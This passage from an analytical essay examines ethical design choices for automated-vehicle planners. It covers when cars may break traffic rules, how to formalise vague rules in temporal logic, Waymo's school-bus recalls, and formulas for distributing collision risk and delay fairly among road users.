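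In 2016 Gerdes and Thornton favoured treating collision avoidance as a constraint and most traffic laws as costs. They reasoned that people already treat traffic laws as costs. Drivers slightly exceed the speed limit, roll through four-way stops and cross a double yellow line to pass a double-parked car. Google's early self-driving cars had trouble at four-way stops because they waited for other drivers to stop completely. A fleet that strictly obeyed every rule might slow traffic and lose public acceptance.

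Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, defend rule-breaking on the narrower ground of safety. They examined responses to a consultation by the Law Commission of England and Wales, which had asked whether an automated vehicle should ever exceed the speed limit or mount the kerb. Opponents of speeding argued that any tolerance would become the real limit, and that a manoeuvre that requires speeding should not have begun. Supporters suggested allowing it, perhaps for no more than 5 or 10 seconds, to finish overtaking before an oncoming car arrives or to slow gradually where the limit drops. They did not support speeding merely because an occupant asked for it.

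A majority would allow the car to mount the kerb as a last resort to avoid a collision, and a small majority would allow this at low speed to let an emergency vehicle through. Only about a third would allow mounting the kerb to keep traffic moving. British law already excuses driving on a footpath to save life, put out a fire or meet a similar emergency, but the courts have said very little about what counts as a similar emergency.

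Reed and colleagues conclude from this disagreement that nobody can list every justified exception in advance. They propose that legislatures, after public consultation, enact an "ethical goal function" that assigns value to possible behaviour. The car would use this function to calculate whether breaking a rule is less risky than obeying it.

This proposal has to account for the discretion used in enforcing traffic law against human drivers. Police and prosecutors overlook many small breaches and never hear of most of the others. An automated vehicle records its speed and position continuously, so every breach leaves evidence. Reed and colleagues ask whether the authorities should then bring a charge each time and which defences would apply. The problem is most serious for strict liability offences. Speeding is one in many places, so the prosecution has to prove only the speed, and the reason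 for it is irrelevant. If a car speeds up for safety, its records could therefore be used as evidence against its operator.

A goal function would also leave much of the original problem unsolved. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that ethicists, lawyers and legislators have not yet supplied one. If it applied all the time, every traffic rule could be traded off against other goals. They consider using it only in exceptional situations, but recognise that somebody would then have to define those situations, which is close to the task they had judged impossible.

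### The duty of care

Gerdes later took a stricter view of traffic law, which he developed with engineers at Ford. In *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022) base this view on the duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm others. They argue that the law as a whole, including court decisions and the instructions judges give to juries, already establishes when a driver may break the traffic code.

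The main source for deciding when an automated vehicle may break a traffic rule is the necessity defence, in which a defendant admits breaking a rule but claims to have had no reasonable alternative. Florida's version requires a real and imminent danger of significant harm that the defendant did not intentionally cause and had no other reasonable way to avoid. The harm avoided must also outweigh the harm done. D'Amato and colleagues turn this into conditions that a planner can check. The car may break a traffic rule if a collision is imminent, no lawful manoeuvre would avoid it, obeying the rule would cause greater harm, and the unlawful manoeuvre breaches no duty to anyone else. Otherwise, the car obeys explicit rules. Where a rule calls for judgement, the car may choose the manoeuvre that helps it or others keep moving, as long as the risk is reasonable.

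To apply these principles, the planner puts boundaries at three distances around the car. The outermost protects the comfort of the ride. Next comes the duty-of-care envelope, the smallest distance from other people and objects that still counts as reasonable care. The innermost is the collision envelope, which is the surface of the car plus a margin for sensor error. When the planner predicts that someone will enter the collision envelope, it searches for a trajectory in this order:

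1. Avoid the collision, keep the duty-of-care distance from everyone and obey the traffic code.
2. If that is impossible, give up the duty-of-care distance from the person or object that created the danger.
3. If that fails too, break the traffic code, provided that the car can return to lawful driving or a safe state by the end of the plan.
4. As a last resort, brake and steer as hard as possible to soften the collision.

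At every step the car must keep its distance from people who had no part in creating the danger. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 6 metres ahead of a car that is travelling at 10 m/s and can brake at 6 m/s². If the car brakes in its lane, it will still be moving at 5.3 m/s when it reaches the pedestrian. If the oncoming lane is empty, the car crosses the double yellow line and nobody gets hurt. If another vehicle is coming and crossing would bring it inside the duty-of-care envelope, the car brakes in its lane and hits the pedestrian.

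Gerdes defends this result in an interview, Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023). He argues that people who follow the rules can expect to travel safely, and that a car should not involve them in somebody else's emergency based on a guess about which crash would be worse. This is persuasive when the alternative is a head-on collision, but less so when it is a narrow miss. The duty-of-care envelope is wider than the collision envelope, and the rule forbids entering either, so a car could hit a pedestrian it might have avoided by passing an oncoming car too closely. D'Amato and colleagues recognise that an overly cautious envelope can remove feasible escape routes. The width of the envelope is therefore partly an ethical choice, even though they describe it as set by physics and law.

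Their account does allow a car to pass a double-parked van, at least where the law lets drivers cross the line to get around an obstruction. A slow cyclist is a harder case. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) considers a car behind a cyclist on a road with double solid yellow lines, and scores possible trajectories by how well they fit the reasons of the people involved. Under the duty-of-care principles, the car has to follow at the cyclist's speed unless local law makes an exception, because no collision is imminent. D'Amato and colleagues accept that strict compliance may reduce mobility, and they tell developers who think a rule is pointless to raise it with the regulator.

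The best argument for this strictness is accountability. Gerdes says in the interview that society holds automated vehicles to account by having them obey its laws, and that human drivers' speeding gives these vehicles no legal basis to speed. If automated vehicles comply, a council can change how they drive by lowering a speed limit, whereas human drivers may ignore the new limit. A company that programs its cars to weigh speeding against other goals has also decided in advance that all of them will break the law whenever the trade-off favors it, unlike a driver who drifts over the limit.

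However, strictly obeying traffic law may make automated vehicles less safe in mixed traffic. Goodall, cited by Reed and colleagues, found that other vehicles struck automated vehicles from behind 4.8 times as often as they struck human-driven ones. He thought that the way automated vehicles stop at intersections probably contributed. The finding supports making automated vehicles predictable to the drivers behind them, but it does not establish that they should break the law.

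### Making a vague rule computable

Both the constraint and the penalty need a test of whether the car is breaking the rule. For a speed limit the test is a comparison of two numbers. German traffic law, by contrast, requires drivers to keep far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop safely even if it brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* (2025), which uses formalised rules to check the decisions of a language model that drives, gives a formula for that distance. In slightly rearranged form it is

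$$d_{\text{safe}} = \frac{v^2}{2a} - \frac{v_{\text{lead}}^2}{2a_{\text{lead}}} + v\,t_d$$

Here v and v_lead are the speeds of the car and the vehicle ahead, a and a_lead are their maximum braking decelerations, and t_d is the car's reaction time. The formula subtracts the braking distance of the vehicle ahead from the car's own, then adds the distance the car covers before it reacts.

If one vehicle follows another, both travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and can brake at 8 m/s², and the follower's reaction time is 1 second, the safe distance is 20 metres. If the vehicle ahead can brake at 10 m/s², the safe distance is 25 metres. If both can brake at 8 m/s² and the reaction time is 0.3 seconds, it is only 6 metres, which most passengers would find alarming at that speed. The formula makes the rule exact, but someone still has to choose what braking rate to assume for the vehicle ahead.

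Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what holds over time, then turns the test into a rule. Its main operators are "always" (written G), "eventually" and "until" (written U). A simple version of the German rule reads

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{vehicle ahead} \rightarrow \text{gap} > d_{\text{safe}})$$

which means that at every moment, if there is a vehicle ahead, the gap exceeds the safe distance. When another driver cuts in, the gap can become too small through no fault of the car, so a workable version also needs an exception that gives the car a few seconds to drop back. *SanDRA* uses a variant of the logic for finite stretches of time. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) lists similar work on German rules for interstates, dual carriageways and intersections, and observes that such rules rely heavily on "always".

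Other versions of the logic measure how well a car keeps a rule. If the safe distance is 20 metres and the gap is 17, the score is −3. Designers can use the score as a constraint, requiring that it never fall below zero, or as a penalty, reducing the reward for each metre the gap falls short. According to *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), researchers had used this approach for basic rules, such as staying in lane and keeping within speed limits, but not for more complex ones, such as those on overtaking or merging in turn.

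Formal rules also make some errors easier to find. Rizaldi and Althoff used a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify a definition of safe distance. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes translating each rule into a timed automaton, a diagram of permitted states with clocks attached, and running several together to find conflicts between the rules.

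Some vague words in traffic law get their meaning only from court cases. American codes tell drivers to stay in a single lane "as nearly as practicable". D'Amato and colleagues cite a Texas decision that allows a driver to leave the lane to some degree to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from a bike lane. A developer can program those two exceptions directly, and similar ones with some confidence. But few violations reach an appeals court, and a ruling in one state does not bind courts in another.

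A "reasonable and prudent" speed is even harder to define. In January 2026, a driverless taxi run by Alphabet's Waymo struck a child who ran into the street near a school in Santa Monica, California, and left her with minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that the car braked from about 17 mph (7.6 m/s) to under 6 mph before contact, and that, according to the company's own model, an attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. NHTSA opened an investigation into how the cars should behave around schools, including their adherence to speed limits. Even if the car was within the limit, 17 mph may not have been prudent with other children and a crossing guard nearby.

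### Driverless cars and school buses

A rule about school buses leaves much less room for interpretation. Drivers must stop for a bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and stay stopped until the signals end. In temporal logic:

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{stopped for bus} \rightarrow (\text{stay stopped}\ \mathbf{U}\ \text{signals off}))$$

Waymo's cars have repeatedly passed stopped school buses illegally. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation in October 2025, after one of the cars passed a school bus with its stop arm extended and students nearby. Because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had probably already happened. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 such incidents and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road at pick-up and drop-off times. The agency's defects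 office then asked Waymo whether it had done so and whether it planned a recall.

Waymo filed the recall in December 2025, covering 3,067 vehicles according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that Waymo had designed the software not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the company as saying that a car that had stopped for a bus could calculate that it might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and then drive on to clear the road. This feature overrode the rule that protects children getting off the bus. The published explanation does not state whether Waymo wrote either objective as a penalty or a constraint. A constraint against moving while the bus's signals were active would have prevented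 this particular error, provided it had no exception for priority vehicles.

The new software was in place by 17 November, before Waymo filed the recall, but violations continued. By late January 2026, Blad reports, Austin had recorded 23, using cameras mounted on the buses, and Atlanta had recorded nine. One incident that month had a different cause. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes the NTSB's preliminary findings. The car stopped for the bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant answered no, although the lights were flashing and two stop arms were out, and the car drove past. A constraint against passing an active bus would not have prevented this, because the assistant had told the software that the signals were inactive. A stricter design could require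 the car to stay stopped whenever its sensor readings conflict with the assistant's answer.

Like Waymo's car, five other vehicles broke the rule by passing the same bus. The counts from Austin and Atlanta can't show whether Waymo's fleet does better or worse than human drivers, because they don't include how many stopped buses the cars met. Waymo says only that its cars safely handle thousands of encounters a week across the country. At that scale, even a low rate would produce regular violations near children. If the cars wrongly passed one bus in a thousand, a fleet that met 5,000 a week would do so five times a week.

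The authorities have responded with traffic citations and recalls. Waymo received 12 citations in less than two months in 2025. A citation penalises one event, whereas a recall treats the behaviour as a defect in every vehicle that runs the software. A recall therefore suits a decision that the company made once for the whole fleet, but it works only if the manufacturer has found the right cause. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that in November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents came after the remedy. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

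In another recall in 2026, NHTSA reported that Waymo's software might let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. Waymo had no remedy ready, so in the meantime it restricted where its cars could drive on freeways.

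## Fairness between road users

Fairness here concerns how a car's driving distributes risk and delay among the people on the road, including its own occupants. A car can obey every traffic rule and still expose some people to far more danger than others. When it overtakes a cyclist, for example, leaving more room reduces the risk to the cyclist but moves the car closer to oncoming traffic, which increases the risk to its occupants and to people in oncoming cars.

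People also use "fairness" for two other problems, equal treatment of groups and access to the service. If a car's sensors miss children more often than adults, children face extra danger even when the planner weights everyone's risk equally. A driverless taxi company that avoids a poor district may treat the residents unfairly, but no term in the cost of a trajectory can correct this, because the cars don't drive there. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), an expert group's report to the European Commission, covers access in a separate recommendation against discriminatory service.

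### Risk for each person

The risk to a person i on a given trajectory is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm to expect from it:

$$R_i = p_i \times H_i$$

A 1% chance of a harm of 0.2 and a 0.2% chance of a harm of 1 are therefore the same risk, 0.002.

The harder part is H. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, measure it on a scale from 0 (nobody hurt) to 1 (the greatest possible harm). They start from the jolt that a collision between A and B gives to A:

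$$\Delta v_A = u \times \frac{m_B}{m_A + m_B}$$

Here m is mass and u is the speed of one relative to the other, which depends on how fast each is moving and on the angle between their directions of travel. If a car of 1,500 kg at 10 m/s hits a standing pedestrian of 75 kg, Δv is 9.5 m/s for the pedestrian and 0.5 m/s for the car. A second equation turns the jolt into harm:

$$H = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,c_0 - c_1 \Delta v - c_{\text{area}}}}$$

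Geisslinger and colleagues used the probability of a serious injury as their measure. They fitted the coefficients to American crash data separately for people protected by a vehicle and for pedestrians, cyclists and others without that protection. c_area depends on where the impact lands. They left out age, sex and property damage, and declined to rank death against a lifelong disability.

### Sum, worst-off and equality

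Once every person has a risk, the planner needs a rule for comparing whole sets of them. Three simple rules are to minimise the sum, the largest individual risk, or the differences between individuals:

$$S = \sum_i R_i \qquad M = \max_i R_i \qquad D = \sum_{i<j} |R_i - R_j|$$

Suppose a car with one passenger is about to overtake a cyclist while another car approaches. Trajectory A passes close to the cyclist. Trajectory B moves out towards the other car, and trajectory C follows the same line as B at a higher speed. The risks below are invented and are given in millionths.

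| Trajectory | Passenger | Oncoming driver | Cyclist | Sum | Largest | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 0 |

A planner that minimises total risk chooses A, although the cyclist then bears three quarters of it. A planner that minimises the largest individual risk chooses B. Minimising the differences in risk between road users also rules out A, but it doesn't distinguish B from C, even though everyone is worse off under C. Equality therefore cannot be the only objective, since a car could achieve it by raising everyone's risk to the same level.

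The largest risk is the same whether three people face risks of 3, 3 and 3 or 0, 0 and 3, so a planner that used only this measure would have no reason to protect the first two people.

Another measure of inequality is the variance of expected harm. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023) bases an egalitarian rule on it, with a weight for each road user, to rule out extremely unequal distributions. Because variance squares the deviations, one person far from the average counts heavily. But minimizing variance alone can favor making someone worse off. If three people face risks of 1, 1 and 5, the variance is 3.6, and tripling the second person's risk lowers it to 2.7 without reducing anyone else's risk.

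The same rules apply to delay. Suppose a car stops to let a driver out of a side street, which delays ten people behind it by 3 seconds each and saves that driver 25 seconds. Stopping adds 5 seconds to the total delay, so a planner that minimises the total drives on. A planner that minimises the longest individual wait lets the driver out. Delay has to be counted separately from risk, because adding the two requires deciding how much risk a second of delay is worth.

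### A planner that combines the rules

Geisslinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) combined several of these ideas in a planner they described in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023. At each time step, the planner generates many candidate trajectories and calculates the risk that each one poses to each road user. A neural network predicts where other road users may go, as a probability distribution around the most likely path, and the planner uses these predictions to calculate collision probabilities. It takes the highest risk along each trajectory rather than the sum, because the risks at successive moments of one encounter are not independent.

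It then sorts the trajectories by validity. A trajectory that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk is allowed only if nothing better is available, so the car stays behind a cyclist when every way past is too dangerous. Among valid trajectories, the planner minimises the sum of three costs, for risk, comfort and mobility. If there are no valid ones, it considers risk alone. The cost of risk is

$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

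and its terms are:

- J_B, the average risk over all road users. (The B is for Bayes, the name that Geisslinger and colleagues use for minimising overall risk.)
- J_E, the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
- J_M, the greatest harm that could befall anyone, raised to a power γ of at least 1.
- J_R, a discount for people who are responsible for the danger.

Combining the terms solves the problem with trajectories B and C, because their average risks differ. It also makes the choice between A and B depend on how the terms are weighted. The average risks are 2.67 for A and 3 for B, and the average differences are 3.33 for A and 0 for B. Ignoring the other two terms, the car chooses B when w_E is more than a tenth of w_B.

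Unlike the worst-off formula above, J_M ignores probability. A 1% chance of a harm of 0.5 is more than five thousand times as large a risk as a one-in-a-million chance of a harm of 0.9, but its J_M is lower. Geisslinger and colleagues accept this because they want a separate term for severity, and they include γ to reduce that term's influence. Raising harms below 1 to the power γ makes them smaller but never changes which of two harms is greater.

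Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* summarises the objection as being that some of the principles have been taken out of context and can directly oppose one another. They clearly can conflict, as A and B show. This is not a fault in a cost function, which exists to settle such conflicts, but the result depends on the weights, which Geisslinger and colleagues leave to a future social consensus. Poszler (2024), in *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems*, still describes how to build high-level values into such systems as an unresolved question.

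The planner distributes risk among road users, but not delay. Its mobility term measures only the car's own progress, so it leaves out delays to the drivers behind.

### Who gained and who lost

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner with equal weights in 2,000 simulated scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic situations. Some were recordings of real traffic and others were designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a "selfish" planner, which minimised only the risk to the car itself, and a standard planner that ignored risk. Most risks were close to zero under all three planners, so they looked at the hundred highest for each group of road users.

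Both planners that took risk into account were safer for everyone than the standard one. The ethical planner exposed the car to about the same risk as the selfish planner did, but substantially lowered the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Geisslinger and colleagues describe this as a shift of risk from vulnerable people to the car, whose risk rose by less than theirs fell. Pedestrians and cyclists still carried the higher risks, because collisions harm them more.

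The simulated accidents gave weaker support. Total harm to road users outside the car was about the same under the ethical and the selfish planner. Geisslinger and colleagues attributed this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. The other road users also followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, so the test left out the responsibility term. TUM (2023) planned to follow the simulations with road tests in its research vehicle, EDGAR.

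Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, applied three of the cost terms (average risk, differences and greatest harm) to reinforcement learning. Their program maximises a return for speed, progress and comfort, subject to a limit on the total expected ethical cost. Fairness is therefore a constraint, but the limit applies to the average over many drives, so a single drive may exceed it. They trained the program on 1,300 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo and tested it in simulation on 75 others. With the strictest limit, the average risks and their spreads were as follows:

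| Version | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (no ethical cost) | 0.082 ± 0.054 | 0.398 ± 0.177 |
| Selfish (only the car's risk limited) | 0.041 ± 0.014 | 0.099 ± 0.070 |
| Ethical (everyone's risk limited) | 0.029 ± 0.016 | 0.071 ± 0.074 |

Most of the benefit to others came from limiting risk at all, since a car that avoids collisions to protect itself also spares the people it would have hit. Counting their risk as well reduced it slightly further, but the difference between the two versions is smaller than the spread in the results. Li and Okhrin emphasise that the ethical version was also safer for the car, but with the loosest limit the selfish version was safer (0.025 against 0.031). In a variant without a memory of past observations, the version trained to protect everyone sometimes put others at more risk than the selfish one did, so a fair cost function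 helps little if the learning algorithm fails to reduce it.

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) questions how planners calculate risk. It argues that the two parties to a possible collision may face different risks, both because one would suffer more harm and because one may know less about what the other is about to do. When a car cuts in from another driver's blind spot, its planner may have enough information to establish that the manoeuvre is safe, while the other driver does not. The paper criticises the 2023 planner for ignoring both differences. The planner does ignore the difference in knowledge, because its collision probabilities rest entirely on the car's own predictions. However, it accounts for the difference in harm, since its equations assign far more harm to a pedestrian than to the car.

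Its alternative calculates the risk of each encounter from the car's side and from the other party's, then minimises the average of the two. In 683 simulated scenarios, this raised the car's risk by 7.5 to 8.7% compared with a planner that considered only the car's side, and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3%. At a T-junction, for example, the car let another vehicle pass before turning left, whereas under the comparison planner it turned in front of that vehicle. But the car merged into a narrower gap when others could predict its movements well. The researchers set by hand how uncertain the other road users were, because models of how people predict an automated vehicle are still at an early stage.

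### May a car favour its occupants?

The case for favouring occupants is partly commercial. Geisslinger and colleagues cite survey research suggesting that passengers want to ride in cars that protect them no matter what, which gives manufacturers a reason to build such cars. A more respectable argument is that if impartial cars put buyers off, people will keep driving themselves, and more of them may die than if automated cars slightly favoured their occupants.

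An automated vehicle's occupants chose the trip and benefit from it, whereas a nearby cyclist is only exposed to its risk. A steel body and airbags also protect the occupants. One of the experts interviewed in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) held that pedestrians and occupants should receive the same consideration.

The formula affects how much favouritism it takes to change the car's choice. Under the worst-off rule, the car takes trajectory B. If its designers multiply the passenger's risk by more than 2, B scores above 6 and the car switches to A. This halves the cyclist's room for error to lower the passenger's risk from 3 to 1. Under the sum, the car takes A even without favouritism.

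The simulations weaken the argument from buyers' reluctance, though their estimates of how much impartiality adds to the car's risk differ. In the 2026 study, it added at most about 9%. In Li and Okhrin's tests, the ethical version was safer for the car than the selfish one under two of the three limits, but its risk was 24% higher under the loosest. A version of the 2026 planner that considered only the risk to others had the worst overall risk, because it exposed its own occupants to high risk and protected others little better than the balanced version did. Equal weight is therefore a reasonable default, and a manufacturer that wants to give its customers' safety more weight should have to justify that to the people outside the car.

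### Should people who cause danger bear more of it?

Geisslinger and colleagues give less weight to a road user's risk when that person is responsible for it, but always count some of it. Their planner assigns each road user a responsibility r between 0 and just under 1 and includes only the fraction 1 − r of that person's risk in the average. Responsibility has three sources. The first is breaking a traffic rule, which the planner detects by calculating the area the person could lawfully reach and checking whether the collision would happen outside it. The second is driving a motor vehicle, which always adds a little responsibility in proportion to the danger created by the vehicle's mass. The third is the ability to avoid the collision. Someone who could have avoided it, such as the driver behind in a rear-end crash, bears more responsibility than someone who could not.

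If the cyclist in the example has swerved out illegally and receives an r of 0.5, the average falls to 1.67 for trajectory A and 2.5 for B. The car then gives the cyclist more room only if w_E exceeds a quarter of w_B, up from a tenth. The discount applies only to the average, so the cyclist still counts in full in the other terms.

As printed in the 2022 paper, J_R is a sum and J_B is an average. With three road users, the two terms together would therefore reward the car for raising the risk to anyone whose r is above one third, an outcome Geisslinger and colleagues expressly wanted to prevent. Dividing J_R by the number of road users fixes this.

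Geisslinger and colleagues argue that the discount is fair to people who keep the rules, and that it may deter pedestrians from stepping out in front of automated vehicles and relying on them to stop. The deterrent is doubtful, since it works only if pedestrians know about the discount, believe it, and think of it at the kerb. The fairness argument is stronger, but a car has little information with which to judge blame. Geisslinger and colleagues concede, citing the philosopher Antti Kauppinen, that running into the road out of carelessness differs from running for one's life, and that a planner will often be unable to distinguish the two. Small children are another difficulty, because they break rules without being to blame.

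The duty-of-care principles that Gerdes developed with Ford use a priority order to reach a similar result. The car may give up its safety margin only around the person who created the danger. This protects uninvolved people without lowering the value of the offender's life in every calculation, and it doesn't require measuring degrees of guilt. It therefore seems the better way to treat responsibility, except where several people share it.

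### Extra weight for vulnerable road users

Pedestrians and cyclists already have high risks in these formulas because H is high for them. Under the sum, their vulnerability still did not stop the car from choosing trajectory A. A weight of more than 4/3 on the cyclist's risk would change that choice, although one could argue that any further weight counts vulnerability twice. With such a weight, A scores above 10 and B scores less.

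Bonnefon and colleagues offer a reason for such a weight in the fifth of their twenty recommendations. Santoni de Sio (2021) notes in *The European Commission report on ethics of connected and automated vehicles* that they were independent experts and did not speak for the Commission. They propose comparing the harm each category of road user suffers with its exposure, for example its share of the total time people spend on the road. If cyclists account for 5% of that time and 15% of deaths, their ratio is 3. If car occupants account for 80% of the time and 48% of deaths, theirs is 0.6. Where the gap is large and cars are involved in many of the deaths, policymakers may require manufacturers to show how their vehicles reduce it, for instance by slowing down near cyclists or giving them more space, even if that leaves less space for other road users.

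They attach three conditions. The vehicle must be able to detect and respond to the group reliably, the group's ratio of harm to exposure must be high, and the change must not raise the total harm to any other category above its current level. The last condition still allows other categories to lose some or all of the safety they gain from automation. If automation reduced injuries among car occupants from 100 a year to 60, a manufacturer could let them rise again to as many as 100 in order to protect cyclists and still comply.

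According to Bonnefon and colleagues, giving cyclists' risk extra weight corrects an inequality that human drivers helped to create, and does not mean valuing cyclists' safety more highly. In a single overtaking manoeuvre, the planner multiplies the cyclist's risk by a number greater than 1 under either rationale. The rationales differ over time, because a corrective weight should shrink as the inequality does, whereas a weight based on the judgement that cyclists matter more would not.

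Geisslinger's equality term, J_E, compares the people present in one scene, while the recommended ratio compares categories of road user over a year or more. A fleet could even out the risks in every scene and still leave cyclists with a high ratio if its cars often met them on dangerous roads. A manufacturer would need to monitor the ratio across the fleet and adjust the weights accordingly. Such a weight can easily be added without acknowledgment, as in Li and Okhrin's program. Its ethical cost treats all road users equally, but its reward function subtracts 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist and only 10 for hitting a vehicle.

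Bonnefon and colleagues recommend no separate rule for unavoidable crashes. They think it may be wrong for a car to choose a particular person to hit, and note that nobody can say exactly when ordinary risk management turns into a dilemma. They consider a car's behaviour in such a crash acceptable by default if the car distributed risk properly throughout the events leading up to the crash and no reasonable earlier action would have prevented it.

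### Uncertain harm and undetected people

All these comparisons depend on the car's estimates of harm before anyone is hurt. Small errors in speed can change these estimates a lot because harm follows an S-shaped curve. With invented coefficients (c₀ = 5, c₁ = 0.3 and no term for the impact area), the pedestrian's jolt of 9.5 m/s gives a harm of about 0.10. If the car misjudges the speed and the real jolt is 20% greater, the harm is 0.17.

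Such an error can reverse a decision. In the overtaking example, the sum favours A because its total is 8, against 9 for B, but if the harm to the cyclist is more than a third higher than estimated, B has the lower total. The worst-off rule is more robust here, since it favours B unless the estimate is more than double the true figure. A careful planner would treat totals as close as 8 and 9 as a tie and decide on other grounds.

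Systematic errors are worse than random ones because they shift risk onto the same people every time. Geisslinger and colleagues found a bias in their crash data that would have led to different treatment of passengers sitting beside the driver, and they removed it by assuming the two sides of the car were symmetrical. They modelled only uncertainty about where other road users will go, not errors in detecting and locating them.

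Unequal treatment of groups enters the calculation through detection. Suppose a roadside scan detects 95% of adults and 80% of children, and the chance that someone is there before the scan is 5% in either case. If the scan detects nobody, the chance that someone is there falls to 0.3% for an adult and 1.0% for a child. A planner that uses the average detection rate, 87.5%, estimates 0.7% for both. It therefore underestimates the danger to children by about a third, and this error carries into every formula in this section. The equality term cannot correct it, because the planner's estimates of the two risks are equal.

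Giving more weight to children's risk would not help much, since the car can apply that weight only to children it has recognised. Bonnefon and colleagues' condition that a car must detect a group reliably before giving it extra protection has the same weakness. The condition sensibly stops manufacturers from relying on a classifier that doesn't work, but it could also deny extra protection to the people whom the sensors miss most often. They do recommend auditing the algorithms for unwanted consequences, and an audit that compared detection rates by group would at least show who is being missed. Until engineers close the gaps in detection, the remedy has to depend on the place instead of the person. For example, a car can slow down on a street beside a school even if it has detected no children.

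## Reciprocity

Reciprocity means treating others as they have treated you. Drivers rely on it at four-way stops and where lanes merge, giving way because others do and taking their turn when it comes. The formulas for fairness compare the risk or delay each person ends up with, but reciprocity also depends on what people did beforehand.

Altruism differs from reciprocity because an altruist cares about other people's outcomes regardless of how they behave. Suppose a driver in a lane that is about to end wants to merge in front of an automated car. An altruistic car makes room if the driver has enough to gain. A car designed for fairness makes room if the driver would otherwise wait much longer than everyone else. A reciprocating car makes room if the last vehicle through came from its own lane. Usually all three do the same thing. But if the last two vehicles through came from the ending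 lane, the altruistic car may let in a third, while the reciprocating car takes its turn.

### Social value orientation

Most attempts to write consideration for others into a driving reward use social value orientation, a measure from psychology of how much weight a person gives to someone else's reward. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, express it as an angle φ:

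$$g = \cos(\varphi)\, r_{\text{self}} + \sin(\varphi)\, r_{\text{other}}$$

Here r_self is the driver's own reward, r_other is the other driver's, and g is what the driver tries to maximise. In the merge, suppose yielding delays the car by 3 seconds and saves the other driver 5. Yielding then changes g by 5 sin φ − 3 cos φ, compared with going first.

| Angle | Name for a driver near this angle | Change in g from yielding | What the car does |
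|---|---|---|---|
| −45° | Competitive | −5.7 | Goes first |
| 0° | Egoistic | −3.0 | Goes first |
| 30° | (between egoistic and prosocial) | −0.1 | Goes first |
| 45° | Prosocial | +1.4 | Yields |
| 90° | Altruistic | +5.0 | Yields |

The car yields when tan φ is greater than 3/5, or when φ is above about 31°. Tan φ is the weight the car gives the other driver's time relative to its own. At 31°, a second of the other driver's time counts as much as 0.6 seconds of the car's own, and at 45° the two count equally. At 90°, the car gives its own time no weight, so it would wait a minute to save the other driver one second.

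*Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) objects that some rewards cannot be sorted into "self" and "other". Avoiding a collision, for example, benefits both drivers. The objection matters less if collision avoidance is a constraint rather than a reward, since the angle is then needed only to weigh one driver's time and comfort against the other's.

### Estimating a driver's angle

Schwarting and colleagues mainly use the angle to predict what human drivers will do. They first learned from recorded traffic how people weigh things like delay, comfort and distance from other cars. While the car is driving, the software calculates the trajectory a nearby driver would follow at each of a range of possible angles. It compares these trajectories with the driver's actual movements and treats the angle with the closest match as the most likely. It then uses this angle to predict the driver's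 movements over the next few seconds.

Each driver's best move depends on the others' moves, so the software treats the encounter as a game. It looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no driver could do better by changing only their own plan. In a simulated left turn across oncoming traffic, two egoistic cars drove on and a third, which was altruistic, slowed down. The automated car waited for the first two and turned in front of the third.

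Schwarting and colleagues tested the predictions on 92 merges recorded on US Highway 101. The errors below are relative to a simple method that treats other drivers as moving obstacles that stay in their lanes.

| Prediction method | Error |
|---|---|
| Other drivers as moving obstacles | 1.000 |
| Game in which everyone is egoistic | 0.947 |
| Game with one fixed angle for each driver | 0.821 |
| Game with the angle estimated again and again | 0.753 |

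Modelling the encounter as a game reduced the error by about 5%, but most of the 25% improvement came from the angle. In one merge, the driver in the through lane first refused to make room, then dropped back, then closed the gap once the other car had merged. The estimated angle went from egoistic to prosocial and back within seconds. The angle therefore seems to describe what a driver is doing at the moment rather than the driver's character. That is enough for prediction, but it makes "orientation" a slightly misleading word.

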